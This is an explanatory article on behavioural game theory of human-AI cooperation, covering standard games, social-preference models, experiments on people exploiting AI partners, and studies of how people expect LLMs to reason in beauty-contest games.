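# Behavioural game theory of human-AI cooperation

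## Background: games, human players and AI systems that rely on people

Behavioural game theory is the study of how people actually play strategic games, rather than how ideally rational players would. Much of its evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which volunteers play short, simple games against one another for money. In newer work, one of the players is a machine, which may be a fixed program, a learning algorithm or a large language model (LLM). An LLM is trained on text to produce language, and experimenters can prompt it to play a game. Researchers want to find out whether people cooperate with a machine as they would with another person and, if not, why.

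The answer matters for the design of AI systems as well as for psychology. Several proposals for advanced AI rely on people to judge, correct or direct the system, so how the system treats others depends partly on how those people behave. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jesse Clifton drew attention to this dependence and called for a behavioural game theory of interactions between humans and AI systems. Both his proposal and the relevant experiments use a few terms from standard game theory.

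### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

A game is a situation in which at least one party can do as well as possible only by anticipating what others will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this by comparing kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. Only weight and slope matter for the rock, but the person may dodge or kick back. The parties to a game are its players. A strategy is a complete plan for what a player will do at every point where she might have to act, and a payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for one player. In experiments the payoffs are usually points that convert into cash, which is convenient but imperfect because players may care about things other than their own cash.

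A best response is the choice that gives a player the best outcome, given what she expects the others to do. When every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, the set of choices is a Nash equilibrium (often just "equilibrium"). An equilibrium is stable in the sense that no player can gain by changing only her own choice, but it may not be good for any of them.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard demonstration, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Anwar and Georgalos (2026) used the payoffs below in *Playing Against the Machine*, a laboratory experiment with an LLM chatbot as the partner. They took them from an earlier experiment between people by Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

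| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| Row player defects | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player earns 37 by defecting and 30 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player earns 17 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is therefore her best response either way. The same holds for the column player, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Each player then earns 17, although both would have earned 30 if they had cooperated. Talking beforehand should not help, because players can make and break promises to cooperate without changing their payoffs.

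Clifton, following earlier work in sociology, separates two reasons to defect. "Greed" is the extra payoff from exploiting a cooperator, here 37 − 30 = 7 points, and "fear" is the loss avoided by not cooperating with a defector, here 17 − 0 = 17 points. A player who thinks her partner will cooperate with probability *q* expects to gain 7*q* + 17(1 − *q*), or 17 − 10*q*, by defecting. This gain is always positive, so the standard prediction does not depend on her beliefs. As her trust in her partner grows, the gain shrinks from 17 to 7 and her motive for defecting shifts from protecting herself to taking advantage of her partner.

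The prisoner's dilemma is also a mixed-motive game, meaning the players' interests partly agree (both prefer 30 each to 17 each) and partly conflict (each wants to be the one who gets 37).

### One meeting or many

The argument for defection assumes one-shot play, in which the players meet only once. If they play the same game repeatedly, a choice in one round can affect how the partner behaves in later rounds. But if the players know which round is last, defection is the best choice in that round. Nothing done in the round before can then earn future cooperation, so defection is best there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Reasoning backwards from the last round in this way is called backward induction.

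Experimenters often end a repeated game at random so that players don't know which round will be the last. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Suppose a player's partner uses the "grim trigger" strategy, which is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for good. If she always cooperates, she can expect 5 × 30 = 150 points. If she defects from the start, she gets 37 points in the first round and 17 in each of the four further rounds she can expect, or 105 in total. With these payoffs, cooperating earns her at least as much as defecting whenever the chance of another round is at least (37 − 30)/(37 − 17), or 35 per cent.

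Repeating a game makes cooperation possible but not certain. Against a partner who always defects, the best response is still to defect, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the repeated game alongside the cooperative ones. Which equilibrium the players reach depends on what each expects of the other, which the payoffs alone do not determine. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) list this multiplicity of equilibria as one reason repetition does not fully solve the problem of cooperation. They also point out that some games, such as nuclear war, are not repeated.

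### Three other games

Most of the remaining evidence comes from three games in which players share, trust or contribute.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a fixed sum. If the responder accepts, they divide the sum as proposed, and if she refuses, neither gets anything.

In the trust game, an investor decides how much of a sum to send to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies the transfer, usually by three, and the trustee then decides how much to send back. A trustee who cares only about money returns nothing, and an investor who foresees this sends nothing, although both could have earned more.

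In the public goods game, each member of a group decides how much of her own money to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all members, whether they contributed or not. With four members and a pool that doubles, each dollar contributed creates two dollars for the group but returns only 50 cents to the contributor, so a purely self-interested player keeps everything.

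### What happens to low offers

Of these games, the ultimatum game has been the most awkward for the standard account. Suppose the sum is $10. A responder who wants only money should accept any positive offer, so a proposer who anticipates this should offer the smallest amount allowed. This is not the game's only Nash equilibrium. If the responder's rule is to refuse anything below $5, the proposer's best offer is $5, and the same reasoning supports any other division. An added requirement, subgame perfection, singles out the lopsided division by ruling out threats that a player would not want to carry out when the time came. A self-interested responder who is offered $1 has no reason to refuse it.

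In the ultimatum game, responders often reject small offers, even though they then get nothing. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that proposers offer 40 to 50 per cent of the sum on average, and that responders almost always accept such offers. Acceptance falls as offers get smaller and quickly approaches zero below 20 per cent. Because responders reject low offers, offers of about 40 or 50 per cent also earn the proposer the most, so a large offer need not be a sign of generosity.

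How often people reject offers varies, however. In a 2025 study, *The impact of unfairness experience on cooperative behavior*, participants rejected 42 per cent of extremely unfair offers, 13 per cent of moderately unfair ones and 1 per cent of fair ones. How players get the money and their roles also matters. When Güth and a colleague auctioned the two roles, equal splits almost disappeared and offers settled at around a third. *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which responders who had earned the initial sum rejected unequal offers more often than those who had been given it. Play came closest to the textbook outcome in a few small-scale societies, where proposers offered the equivalent of about $1.50 out of $10 and responders accepted nearly every offer. Even so, *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, a 2026 modelling study that draws on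 cross-cultural experiments and several meta-analyses, concludes that experiments across societies consistently do not find the subgame-perfect pattern.

Rejections reveal more about people's motives than cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma would. Somebody who cooperates there may simply want to maximise the two players' combined earnings. A responder who refuses $2 out of $10 leaves both players with nothing, which neither self-interest nor concern for the total can explain. Güth and Kocher conclude that the results contradict the assumption that people always maximise their own payoff, but not the assumption that they are rational in some broader sense. A responder may have consistent aims that include the other player's share. For instance, if each dollar by which she falls behind bothers her as much as losing 50 cents, an offer of $2 is worth $2 minus half of the $6 gap, or −$1, so she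 is better off refusing it.

Game theorists use the term social preferences for the weight that a player gives to other players' payoffs and to fairness. Behavioural game theory adds these preferences to the standard account. It also allows for players who look only a few steps ahead, doubt how clever the others are, make mistakes and learn from one round to the next. According to van Damme (2015), the field grew out of experiments that showed systematic violations of standard theory, and it draws on psychology to better explain how humans play. It still uses the standard games and the notion of a best response, but bases its account of the players on measurements rather than assumptions.

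Those measurements come overwhelmingly from games between people, and they may not carry over to games with machines. Replacing a human player with a machine leaves the payoffs unchanged. As Anwar and Georgalos point out, the equilibria are also the same, and standard theory does not predict whether people will behave differently. One reason they might is that refusing a stingy offer punishes the person who made it, but it is much less clear whom the refusal punishes when a program made the offer. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) states that human groups sustain cooperation through reciprocity, trust and fairness, and that people often apply these norms differently to machines.

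### Where people enter AI systems

A person can be a machine's opponent or partner in a game, and can also be part of how the machine makes decisions. A system has a human in the loop when its behaviour depends on choices, judgements or feedback that people give during its training or use. Clifton names three designs of this kind.

In the version of reward modelling that Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, people judge a system's outputs, for example by choosing the better of two answers. Developers train a reward model to predict these judgements, then use its predictions to train another model.

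In iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, a person decides how to divide a task among many copies of a model and what to do with their answers. Developers then train a new model to imitate the combined result, and the cycle repeats with copies of the new model.

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is Eric Drexler's picture of advanced AI as many bounded services instead of one unified agent. In it, people decide which services to use, what to use them for, and how to deal with other people who have powerful services of their own.

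### Clifton's questions

Clifton wrote the agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that studies how to prevent conflict involving advanced AI. The agenda covers how actors with transformative AI might fail to cooperate, from arms races to carrying out threats. Transformative AI is AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Much of the agenda deals with powerful AI agents, but section 6 discusses systems with humans in the loop. In these systems, Clifton argued, "human responses will determine the outcomes of opportunities for cooperation and conflict."

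Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because the row player in the payoff table above chooses only the row, and the outcome also depends on the column. The claim is closest to true when the machine's behaviour is fixed or easy to predict, because the person's choice then settles the result. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that nobody can forecast how such a system will fare by analysing the machine alone or by assuming an ideally rational person beside it. Clifton supports this with the rejected ultimatum offers and with bargaining experiments in which people often reach agreements other than those that the two best-known theoretical solutions prescribe. Conitzer and Oesterheld, who cite the agenda, prefer to lay the foundations of cooperative AI with game theory and mention the study of human behaviour as one possible approach among several. However, they are mainly concerned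 with AI agents that meet other AI agents, where evidence about people is less pressing.

Several of the questions in section 6 concern credibility. A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others have reason to believe its maker will carry out. Clifton asked under what circumstances people become convinced that an artificial agent's commitments are credible, and how they behave when they are convinced and when they are not. He also asked how quickly players bind themselves when a game lets them, and how the others react. He cites a war-game experiment that suggests enforceability matters a lot, since participants went to war much more often when commitments were not enforceable.

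It is also unclear how far behaviour depends on the stakes. Clifton worries about catastrophic failures, whereas laboratory payments are small; in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, five rounds of full cooperation were worth £12. In early ultimatum game experiments, raising the sum from $10 to $100 produced much the same offers and rejections, but Clifton also cites a 2011 paper by Steffen Andersen and colleagues titled "Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games".

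Clifton also asked how people model the reasoning of intelligent computers. In experiments with human opponents, players tend to assume that the others think fewer steps ahead than they do. They may not assume this about a computer they believe to be highly intelligent, and a player who expects the opponent to think further ahead has reason to choose differently.

The last of these questions applies to the evidence itself. Attitudes towards the credibility of artificial agents may change as people get used to intelligent machines in daily life. In January 2020, almost three years before the release of ChatGPT, Clifton asked what such a change would mean for behavioural evidence collected at that time. Participants in an experiment from the 2010s and in one from 2026 may face identical payoffs but expect quite different things from a machine partner, so a study's result should be reported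 with its date and the kind of machine its participants met.

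## How much people care about a machine's payoff

Someone who refuses $2 out of $10 in an ultimatum game gives up money because of how her share compares with the proposer's. Whether she would refuse the same offer from a program depends partly on how much she cares about the other side's payoff, and on whether she cares less when the other side is a machine.

### The Fehr-Schmidt model

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model of social preferences in which a player values her own payoff but dislikes inequality. For two players, her utility (what an outcome is worth to her overall) is

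U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

where x is her payoff and y is the other player's. If she is behind, each point of the gap costs her α points of utility. If she is ahead, each point costs her β. Only one of these terms can apply at a time, and neither applies when the payoffs are equal. The responder in the earlier example, who valued a $2 offer at −$1, had an α of 0.5.

α is roughly envy and β is roughly guilt. When a player is ahead, the formula simplifies to (1 − β)x + βy, so β is also the weight she gives to the other player's payoff. If β is 0, she ignores that payoff, and if β is 0.5, she values it as much as her own.

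In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0, a player who expects her partner to cooperate has a utility of 30 if she cooperates too, because both get 30. If she defects, she gets 37 and her partner gets nothing, so her utility is 37 − 37β. She therefore cooperates only if β is at least 7/37, or about 0.19.

Suppose her β is 0.3 towards people and 0.1 towards machines. Defecting on a person is worth 37 − 11.1 = 25.9 to her, which is less than 30, so she cooperates. Defecting on a machine is worth 37 − 3.7 = 33.3, so she defects. The points at stake and her expectations are the same in both cases.

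Different expectations could produce the same behaviour, however. If her partner defects, cooperating leaves her with nothing and 37 points behind. With a β of 0.3 and an α of zero, she should therefore cooperate only if she thinks the chance that her partner will cooperate is at least 17/21.1, or about 81 per cent. A player who cares equally about people and machines, but thinks a person is 90 per cent likely to cooperate and a machine 70 per cent, would also cooperate with the person and defect on the machine. We cannot tell from her choices alone whether she cares less about the machine or trusts it less.

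### Exploitation without mistrust

The machine penalty is the drop in people's cooperation when they believe their partner is a machine rather than a person. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested whether mistrust explains this drop by running nine online experiments with nearly 2,000 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant played one game once and knew whether their partner was an anonymous person or an AI agent. In the first four experiments, participants read that developers were designing the AI to reason similarly to humans. The researchers made the AI cooperate about as often as people had in the same role. Participants also predicted what their partner would do.

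The trust game in these experiments was simpler than the usual version. The first mover could end the game with 30 points each or let the second mover decide. The second mover chose between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for her partner. Each point was worth two cents, so she earned 60 cents more by leaving her partner with nothing.

The table gives the main results. Its second column shows the smallest β, calculated from the payoffs, at which a player would cooperate with a partner she expected to cooperate. A dash means her own payoff already favours cooperating with such a partner.

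| Game and role | β needed to cooperate | Expected cooperation from a person / an AI | Cooperated with a person / an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first mover | – | 56% / 55% | 74% / 78% |
| Trust game, second mover | 0.30 | 79% / 83% | 75% / 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.30 | 59% / 52% | 49% / 36% |
| Chicken | 0.38 | 67% / 70% | 69% / 56% |
| Stag hunt | – | 78% / 79% | 86% / 80% |

The clearest evidence comes from second movers in the trust game. They already knew that their partner had cooperated, so their choice required no trust, yet they were less than half as likely to return the favour to an AI as to a person. First movers, who did have to trust their partner, took the risk about as often with an AI as with a person.

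In the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, the partners chose at the same time, so participants' choices could depend on what they expected their partner to do. Participants expected similar levels of cooperation from people and AIs. Among those who expected their partner to cooperate, 71 per cent cooperated with a person in the prisoner's dilemma and 54 per cent with an AI. In Chicken, the figures were 73 and 57 per cent. These two games provide weaker evidence than the trust game because Karpus and colleagues used one-tailed tests for the overall gaps in cooperation. Two-tailed tests would have put both p-values just above the usual 5 per cent threshold.

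A stag hunt experiment tested whether people simply like beating machines. Mutual cooperation paid each player 100 points, while a player who defected on a cooperator got 50 and left the partner with nothing. Somebody who mainly wanted to come out ahead of a machine would defect and accept the smaller payoff. Few participants did so, and the difference between human and machine partners was not significant.

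Another weakness of the trust game is that a first mover may cooperate for selfish reasons, because 70 points is also her own best outcome, so a second mover may feel that she owes her partner nothing. The researchers' last experiment used a game in which the partner's cooperation could only be an act of kindness. Player one could pass the move to player two, who could pass it back at some risk to herself and with no chance of earning more than by stopping. Player one then chose between $1 each and $2 for herself alone. Of the participants who faced this choice, 43 per cent shared with a person and 22 per cent with an AI, and those who exploited the AI reported feeling less guilty than those who exploited a person. Only about 50 participants in each group got this far.

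In the Fehr-Schmidt model, this last choice requires a β of at least 0.5, compared with 0.3 for the second mover in the trust game. As the model predicts, fewer people cooperated at the higher threshold, whether their partner was a person or an AI. If people cooperated only because they disliked inequality, the trust game figures would mean that about three-quarters of participants had a β of at least 0.3 towards a person, and about one-third did towards an AI.

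Karpus and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but incomplete, because dislike of inequality doesn't fully explain cooperation between people either. They suggest that people may cooperate to repay a sacrifice. A person who cooperates gives up a selfish option, but a machine may seem to have given up nothing because it only did what it was programmed to do. The Fehr-Schmidt model cannot represent this difference because it depends only on final payoffs. Under both explanations, the penalty comes from people's preferences rather than their expectations. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* describes the result as a possible inequality of obligations, in which people expect a machine to cooperate but feel less bound to cooperate in return.

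The pattern also differs from the way people treat outsiders. In earlier experiments with the same games, people cooperated less with members of other groups because they expected less cooperation from them. Karpus and colleagues conclude, uncomfortably for designers, that people may find it easier to take advantage of AI systems if everyone knows the systems are benevolent by default. However, the games left out much that could change this. Talking beforehand removes the penalty in some other studies, but these players could not do so. They also met only once and could not reward or punish each other as members of a group might.

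### Japan and the United States

These participants came from the United States, and people elsewhere may treat machines differently. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, with translated instructions and comparable payments. They compared the results with those of the 604 Americans who had played these games in the 2021 paper.

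| Cooperated with a person / an AI | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second mover | 66% / 56% | 75% / 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 41% / 42% | 49% / 36% |

The researchers found no significant machine penalty in Japan in either game, although they had predicted that the Japanese participants would exploit the AI too, perhaps less than the Americans did. There may still be a penalty. In the combined data for second movers in the trust game and players in the prisoner's dilemma who expected cooperation, 69 per cent cooperated with a person and 61 per cent with an AI. A study of this size had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a difference that small.

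There is better evidence that the penalty is smaller in Japan than in the United States, but it comes mainly from the trust game. Japanese second movers were significantly more likely than American ones to cooperate with the AI, and the gap between their cooperation with humans and with the AI was significantly narrower. The difference between the countries remained significant with the two games combined, but not in the prisoner's dilemma alone.

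Karpus and colleagues also asked participants how they felt about the outcome. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 among Americans. Americans who had exploited a person rated their guilt higher, at 1.5, while Japanese participants felt similarly about exploiting a person or an AI. If β is a kind of guilt, these ratings suggest why it might depend on the partner for Americans but not for Japanese participants. But they cannot show that guilt prevents exploitation, because they come only from people who had already defected. Those who would have felt guiltiest may have cooperated and so been excluded from the comparison.

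The researchers offer several tentative explanations. An earlier study found that people in Japan were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can experience emotions. Japanese participants may also have worried more about their reputation, or more readily imagined a person who would gain from the AI's success. Country of residence is a proxy for many other differences, including language and economic circumstances. The date also matters, because the researchers collected the Japanese data in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

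### Who gets the machine's money

In this comparison, nobody received the points that the AI earned. Participants who cooperated with the AI gave up real money to raise its score, whereas those who cooperated with a person earned that person real money. Part of the machine penalty could therefore be a response to whether another person gets the money.

Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, examined the instructions of 160 studies and found that 132 did not tell participants what would happen to the machine's earnings. The arrangements in the other 28 varied widely, so the researchers compared several in a single experiment with 1,198 people in the United States, 899 of whom made decisions.

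Each decision maker faced 30 choices between two ways of dividing money, one better for herself and the other less selfish. The other player was passive in some groups, while in others that player moved first and could either fix the division or leave it to the decision maker. The researchers paid out one randomly selected choice. They estimated how much weight decision makers gave to the other player's payoff, using a model that extends the Fehr-Schmidt approach to include rewarding kindness and punishing unkindness.

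| Who receives the other player's earnings | Earlier studies | Less selfish choices | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human partner | – | 29.9% | 0.35 |
| An uninvolved person behind the machine | 7 | 24.3% | 0.24 |
| The machine's programmer | 2 | 23.5% | 0.25 |
| The machine itself | 14 | 13.4% | about 0 |
| Nobody | 5 | 9.4% | about 0 |
| The instructions don't say | 132 | 14.5% | about 0 |

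When earning more than a human partner, the average participant was willing to give up about 53 pence to raise the partner's earnings by £1. This fell to about 31 pence if the partner was a machine that earned money for a person, and to practically nothing if no person benefited from the machine's earnings or the instructions did not say whether anyone did.

People seem to mind falling behind a machine about as little as falling behind a person, although how much they mind being ahead depends on the partner. In the formula above, α, the aversion to being behind, was about 0.07 towards people and also close to zero towards every kind of machine.

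These estimates also show why the size of the penalty should vary from game to game. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0, where the threshold is 0.19, a participant with the average weights would cooperate with a trusted person and with a trusted machine that earned money for a person, but not with a machine that earned money for nobody. In the 2021 trust game, where the threshold is 0.30, the same participant would cooperate only with the trusted person. Participants' weights vary around these averages, so the cooperation rate would fall gradually as the threshold rose.

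von Schenk and colleagues found considerable variation when they sorted their participants into types. With human partners, 73 per cent belonged to a type that dislikes being ahead and repays kindness. Only 11 per cent belonged to a type that prefers to be ahead of others, which the researchers call spiteful. When nobody received the machine's earnings, the second figure rose to 55 per cent. "Spiteful" is a harsh word for this behaviour, given that there was nobody to spite.

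### A bias or a reasonable response?

Treating a machine differently from a person is a bias only if the two cases are alike in the ways that matter, and they are not alike if the machine's payoff goes to nobody. In the prisoner's dilemma above, two people who both cooperate receive 60 points' worth of money between them, compared with 37 if one of them defects. If a person instead plays with a cooperating machine that has no beneficiary, she receives 30 points' worth of money if she cooperates and 37 if she defects, and nobody else receives anything. Even a player who valued everyone's earnings equally would therefore defect, unless she wanted to save the experimenter money.

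Much of the penalty that von Schenk and colleagues measured fits this explanation. The share of less selfish choices fell from 29.9 per cent with a human partner to 9.4 per cent with a machine whose earnings nobody received, a drop of about 20 percentage points. Giving the machine's earnings to an uninvolved person restored about 15 points. The remaining gap of five or six points is harder to justify, since a person received the money either way. The researchers suggest that the recipient seems more distant when a machine stands between them and the person choosing.

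People's beliefs about where the money goes also seem self-serving. Among participants who had played without being told who received the machine's earnings, 42 per cent thought that nobody did. Only 18 per cent thought so among 150 people who read the same instructions but did not play and had nothing to gain from any particular answer. It is reasonable to give nothing to a machine that earns money for nobody, but less reasonable to believe that nobody gets the money because this makes selfishness easier to excuse.

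The 2021 experiments provide some evidence that naming a beneficiary does not always stop people from exploiting an AI. In their replications, Karpus and colleagues told half of the participants that the AI earned money for the institution it represented, but participants still exploited it in the trust game. People may have less sympathy for an institution than for an individual. In the later experiment, however, the programmer's share went into the researchers' budget, and participants were nearly as generous as they were to an uninvolved person. Neither study settles how people would treat a machine that acts for someone they can identify.

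Outside the laboratory, a company or a user usually gains when an AI system does well, but people who deal with the system often don't know who benefits. A driver who cuts in front of an empty self-driving taxi may think she is inconveniencing only a machine, but the delay costs its owner money and may keep a passenger waiting. She therefore can't justify her behaviour as a defector in the laboratory might, by saying that no person loses. If people cooperate less with machines partly because they don't know who benefits, telling them is a more obvious remedy than making the machine seem human.

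### What the reviews found

Earlier reviews found similar results. In *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, March (2019) surveyed 90 experiments with computer players and concluded that people generally behave more selfishly and more rationally towards computers than towards other people. In public goods games, for example, people contribute about 50 per cent less when the other members of the group are computers.

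That figure may overstate how selfishly people would treat an AI system with people behind it, because economists often use computer players specifically to remove social motives. In the typical public goods experiment of this kind, the computers repeat choices that people made in an earlier session, so a participant can't influence them, and the computers' earnings usually don't go to other participants. Researchers attribute most of what participants still contribute to confusion about the game. The drop therefore measures how much people give when they have almost no social reason to give. March also notes that few of the studies set out to examine how behaviour changes when computers replace people.

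A more recent meta-analysis, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026), found more mixed results. It reviewed 162 studies comparing human partners with artificial ones, including robots and chatbots, and pooled the results of 146. It included only comparisons in which both partners played the same role and performed equally well. This excludes cases where people respond to a machine differently because it behaves differently.

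The 2025 preprint *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* reports effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A negative value here means that people showed less of the behaviour towards artificial partners than towards humans.

| Behaviour | Studies | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
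|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing in dictator games | 9 | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Behavioural trust, such as taking a risk that depends on the partner | 18 | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | 13 | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 |

The lack of a clear difference in trust matches the 2021 experiments, where first movers in the trust game, who had to rely on their partner, treated the AI and the person alike. The drop in prosocial behaviour also fits, because sharing in a dictator game costs the giver money and benefits only the receiver. Zhou and colleagues found that people attribute less capacity for intentional action to artificial partners (*g* = −0.71), which is consistent with the idea that a machine's cooperation doesn't count as a sacrifice.

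The result for strategic choices is harder to reconcile with a large machine penalty. A standard conversion puts the American gap in the 2021 experiments at about −0.3 in the prisoner's dilemma and almost −1 for second movers in the trust game, both well outside the interval in the table. The mismatch may arise because the category combines games in which a player can exploit her partner with games like the stag hunt, in which she has little reason to. But if the effect were strong in some games and weak in others, results should vary more across the 13 studies than they did, since the differences were modest and not statistically significant.

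The 2021 trust game result is therefore an unreliable guide to the typical size of the penalty. The pooled estimate still points towards less cooperation with machines, and its interval only just includes zero. The evidence of a difference is strongest in games where one player simply decides how much to give another, though it comes from only nine studies. Zhou and colleagues completed their search in February 2024, so their results provide little evidence on how people treat the more capable AI agents released since.

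## What people believe about how a machine reasons

Von Schenk and colleagues' decision makers could see what each option would pay both sides, so they didn't have to predict anything. In most games, a player must predict her partner's choice, even if she doesn't care about the partner's payoff. Karpus and colleagues' participants expected about as much cooperation from an AI as from a person, but people may also have beliefs about how far ahead a machine reasons. Clifton asked whether people expect an intelligent computer to use more steps of reasoning than a human opponent.

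Researchers usually study these beliefs with the beauty contest, a game in which each player chooses a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The prize is fixed, so the players cannot earn more in total by cooperating. Unless a player wants to lose, caring about the others gives her little reason to prefer one number to another, so her choice depends almost entirely on what she thinks they will choose.

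### Levels of reasoning

Level-k reasoning is a model in which each player assumes the others reason one step less than she does. A level 0 player doesn't think about the others and picks a number at random, which gives 50 on average. A level 1 player expects an average of 50 and guesses two thirds of it, or 33.3. A level 2 player expects everyone else to guess 33.3, so she guesses 22.2. In general, a level k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k. As k rises, the guesses approach zero, which is the Nash equilibrium.

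The cognitive hierarchy model drops the odd assumption that everybody else stops at exactly the same level. Each player instead expects a mixture of all the levels below her own. Modellers usually assume that the levels follow a Poisson distribution, as *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) does. If the average level is 1.5, there are three level 1 players for every two at level 0. A level 2 player then expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses 26.7. The table compares the two models, ignoring the effect of a player's own guess on the average, which is small in large groups.

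| Level | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess (average level 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |

Real players guess well above zero. In the economist Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment, the students' guesses averaged 36.7 and nobody chose zero (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, *Strategizing with AI*, 2025). But a high guess does not prove shallow thinking. A player who could work out the equilibrium might still guess 22 because she expects the others to guess 33. She would have done well in Nagel's experiment, where two thirds of the average was 24.5.

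One way to separate a player's reasoning ability from her beliefs about her opponents is to keep the same player and change the opponents. In experiments with human opponents, people guess lower against graduate students than against undergraduates.

### Students against two chatbots

Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, applied this method to machines. In April 2024, 72 students played a three-player beauty contest for £3, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. Their average guess fell from 29 against people to 23 against the LLMs. Half guessed lower against the LLMs, by 18 points on average, but more than a third guessed higher, by 7 on average.

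Much of the fall came from students who chose zero. Three did so against people and eleven against LLMs. When the researchers asked for their reasons, six of the eleven said that LLMs could reason their way to zero. Four others expected the LLMs to cooperate by choosing zero so that everyone would share the prize. This expectation is strange because cooperation doesn't increase the prize in this game, and any other common number would have split the £3 just as well.

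The researchers also identified students with strong strategic reasoning. These students had to choose zero in at least one two-player contest, respond correctly when they knew their opponents' choices, and act consistently with their own predictions. Zero can never lose a two-player contest because the lower guess is always closer to the target. The strong reasoners chose zero against the LLMs about 36 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the other students. This finding is tentative because the difference falls just short of the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, and the paper gives the number of strong reasoners as 12 in one place and 17 in another.

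The order of play is a more serious problem, because every student faced people before LLMs and may have understood the game better by then. In three of the four sessions, students had already played several similar contests before the relevant game against people. In those sessions the average guess fell by only 4 points, which was not statistically significant. The share choosing zero still rose from 5.6 to 16.7 per cent, but this was just short of statistical significance.

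A choice of zero does not prove that a student expected the LLMs to choose zero. If both opponents choose the same positive number *c* and she chooses zero, the target is 4*c*/9, which is closer to zero than to *c*, so she wins. A student who thought only that the two LLMs would give the same answer would therefore have had a good reason to choose zero. The reasons students gave were about rationality and cooperation instead, but they come from eleven people who had no incentive to explain themselves accurately.

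### A mistake that cost nothing

Barak and Costa-Gomes asked GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 the question two months before the students played, and both LLMs chose 50. The students did not learn this until the end. Claude worked out a few possible targets and chose the middle of the range, while GPT-3.5 treated the game as a different one. Neither behaved like the rational opponent some of the students expected.

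The contest shows that some students held a mistaken belief, but the mistake didn't reduce their earnings. If a student guesses *x* and the LLMs guess 50, the target is 2(100 + *x*)/9. For every *x* below 50, the target is closer to *x* than to 50, so a guess of 0 wins the same £3 as a guess of 29 or 49.

A small change to the payments would penalise a student for choosing zero when the other two players choose 50. Suppose the experimenter pays each player £3 minus 10 pence for every point between her guess and the target. Zero is still an equilibrium, but a student who chooses it against two 50s misses the target by 22.2 points and loses £2.22. The best whole number is 29, which costs her only 3 pence. By coincidence, 29 was also the students' average guess against people, so a student who made that guess and treated the chatbots like fellow students would have earned almost the full £3.

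In the 11–20 money request game, a player earns less if she overestimates or underestimates her opponent's depth of reasoning. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than her opponent gets 20 more (*General Social Agents*, 2025). *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) treats 20 as the level 0 choice, 19 as level 1, 18 as level 2 and so on. Suppose a person believes that a machine reasons at level 3 and will ask for 17. She asks for 16 and expects to get 36. If the machine actually asks for 20, she gets 16, but she would have got 39 by asking for 19. If she instead mistakes a level 3 machine for a level 0 one, she asks for 19 and gets 19, but she would have got 36 by asking for 16.

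### How newer models play

LLMs released since then rarely answer 50. Alekseenko and colleagues had five models from 2024 and 2025 play against opponents described as Nagel's students. The models' average guesses ranged from 2.8 for Llama 4 Maverick to 22.2 for GPT-4o mini, all below the students' average of 36.7. The winning number was about 24, so GPT-4o mini came close and Llama 4 Maverick guessed far too low. The prompt also told each model that it had the same knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, so it is unclear how far the guesses reflect the model's own reasoning rather than its representation of a student's.

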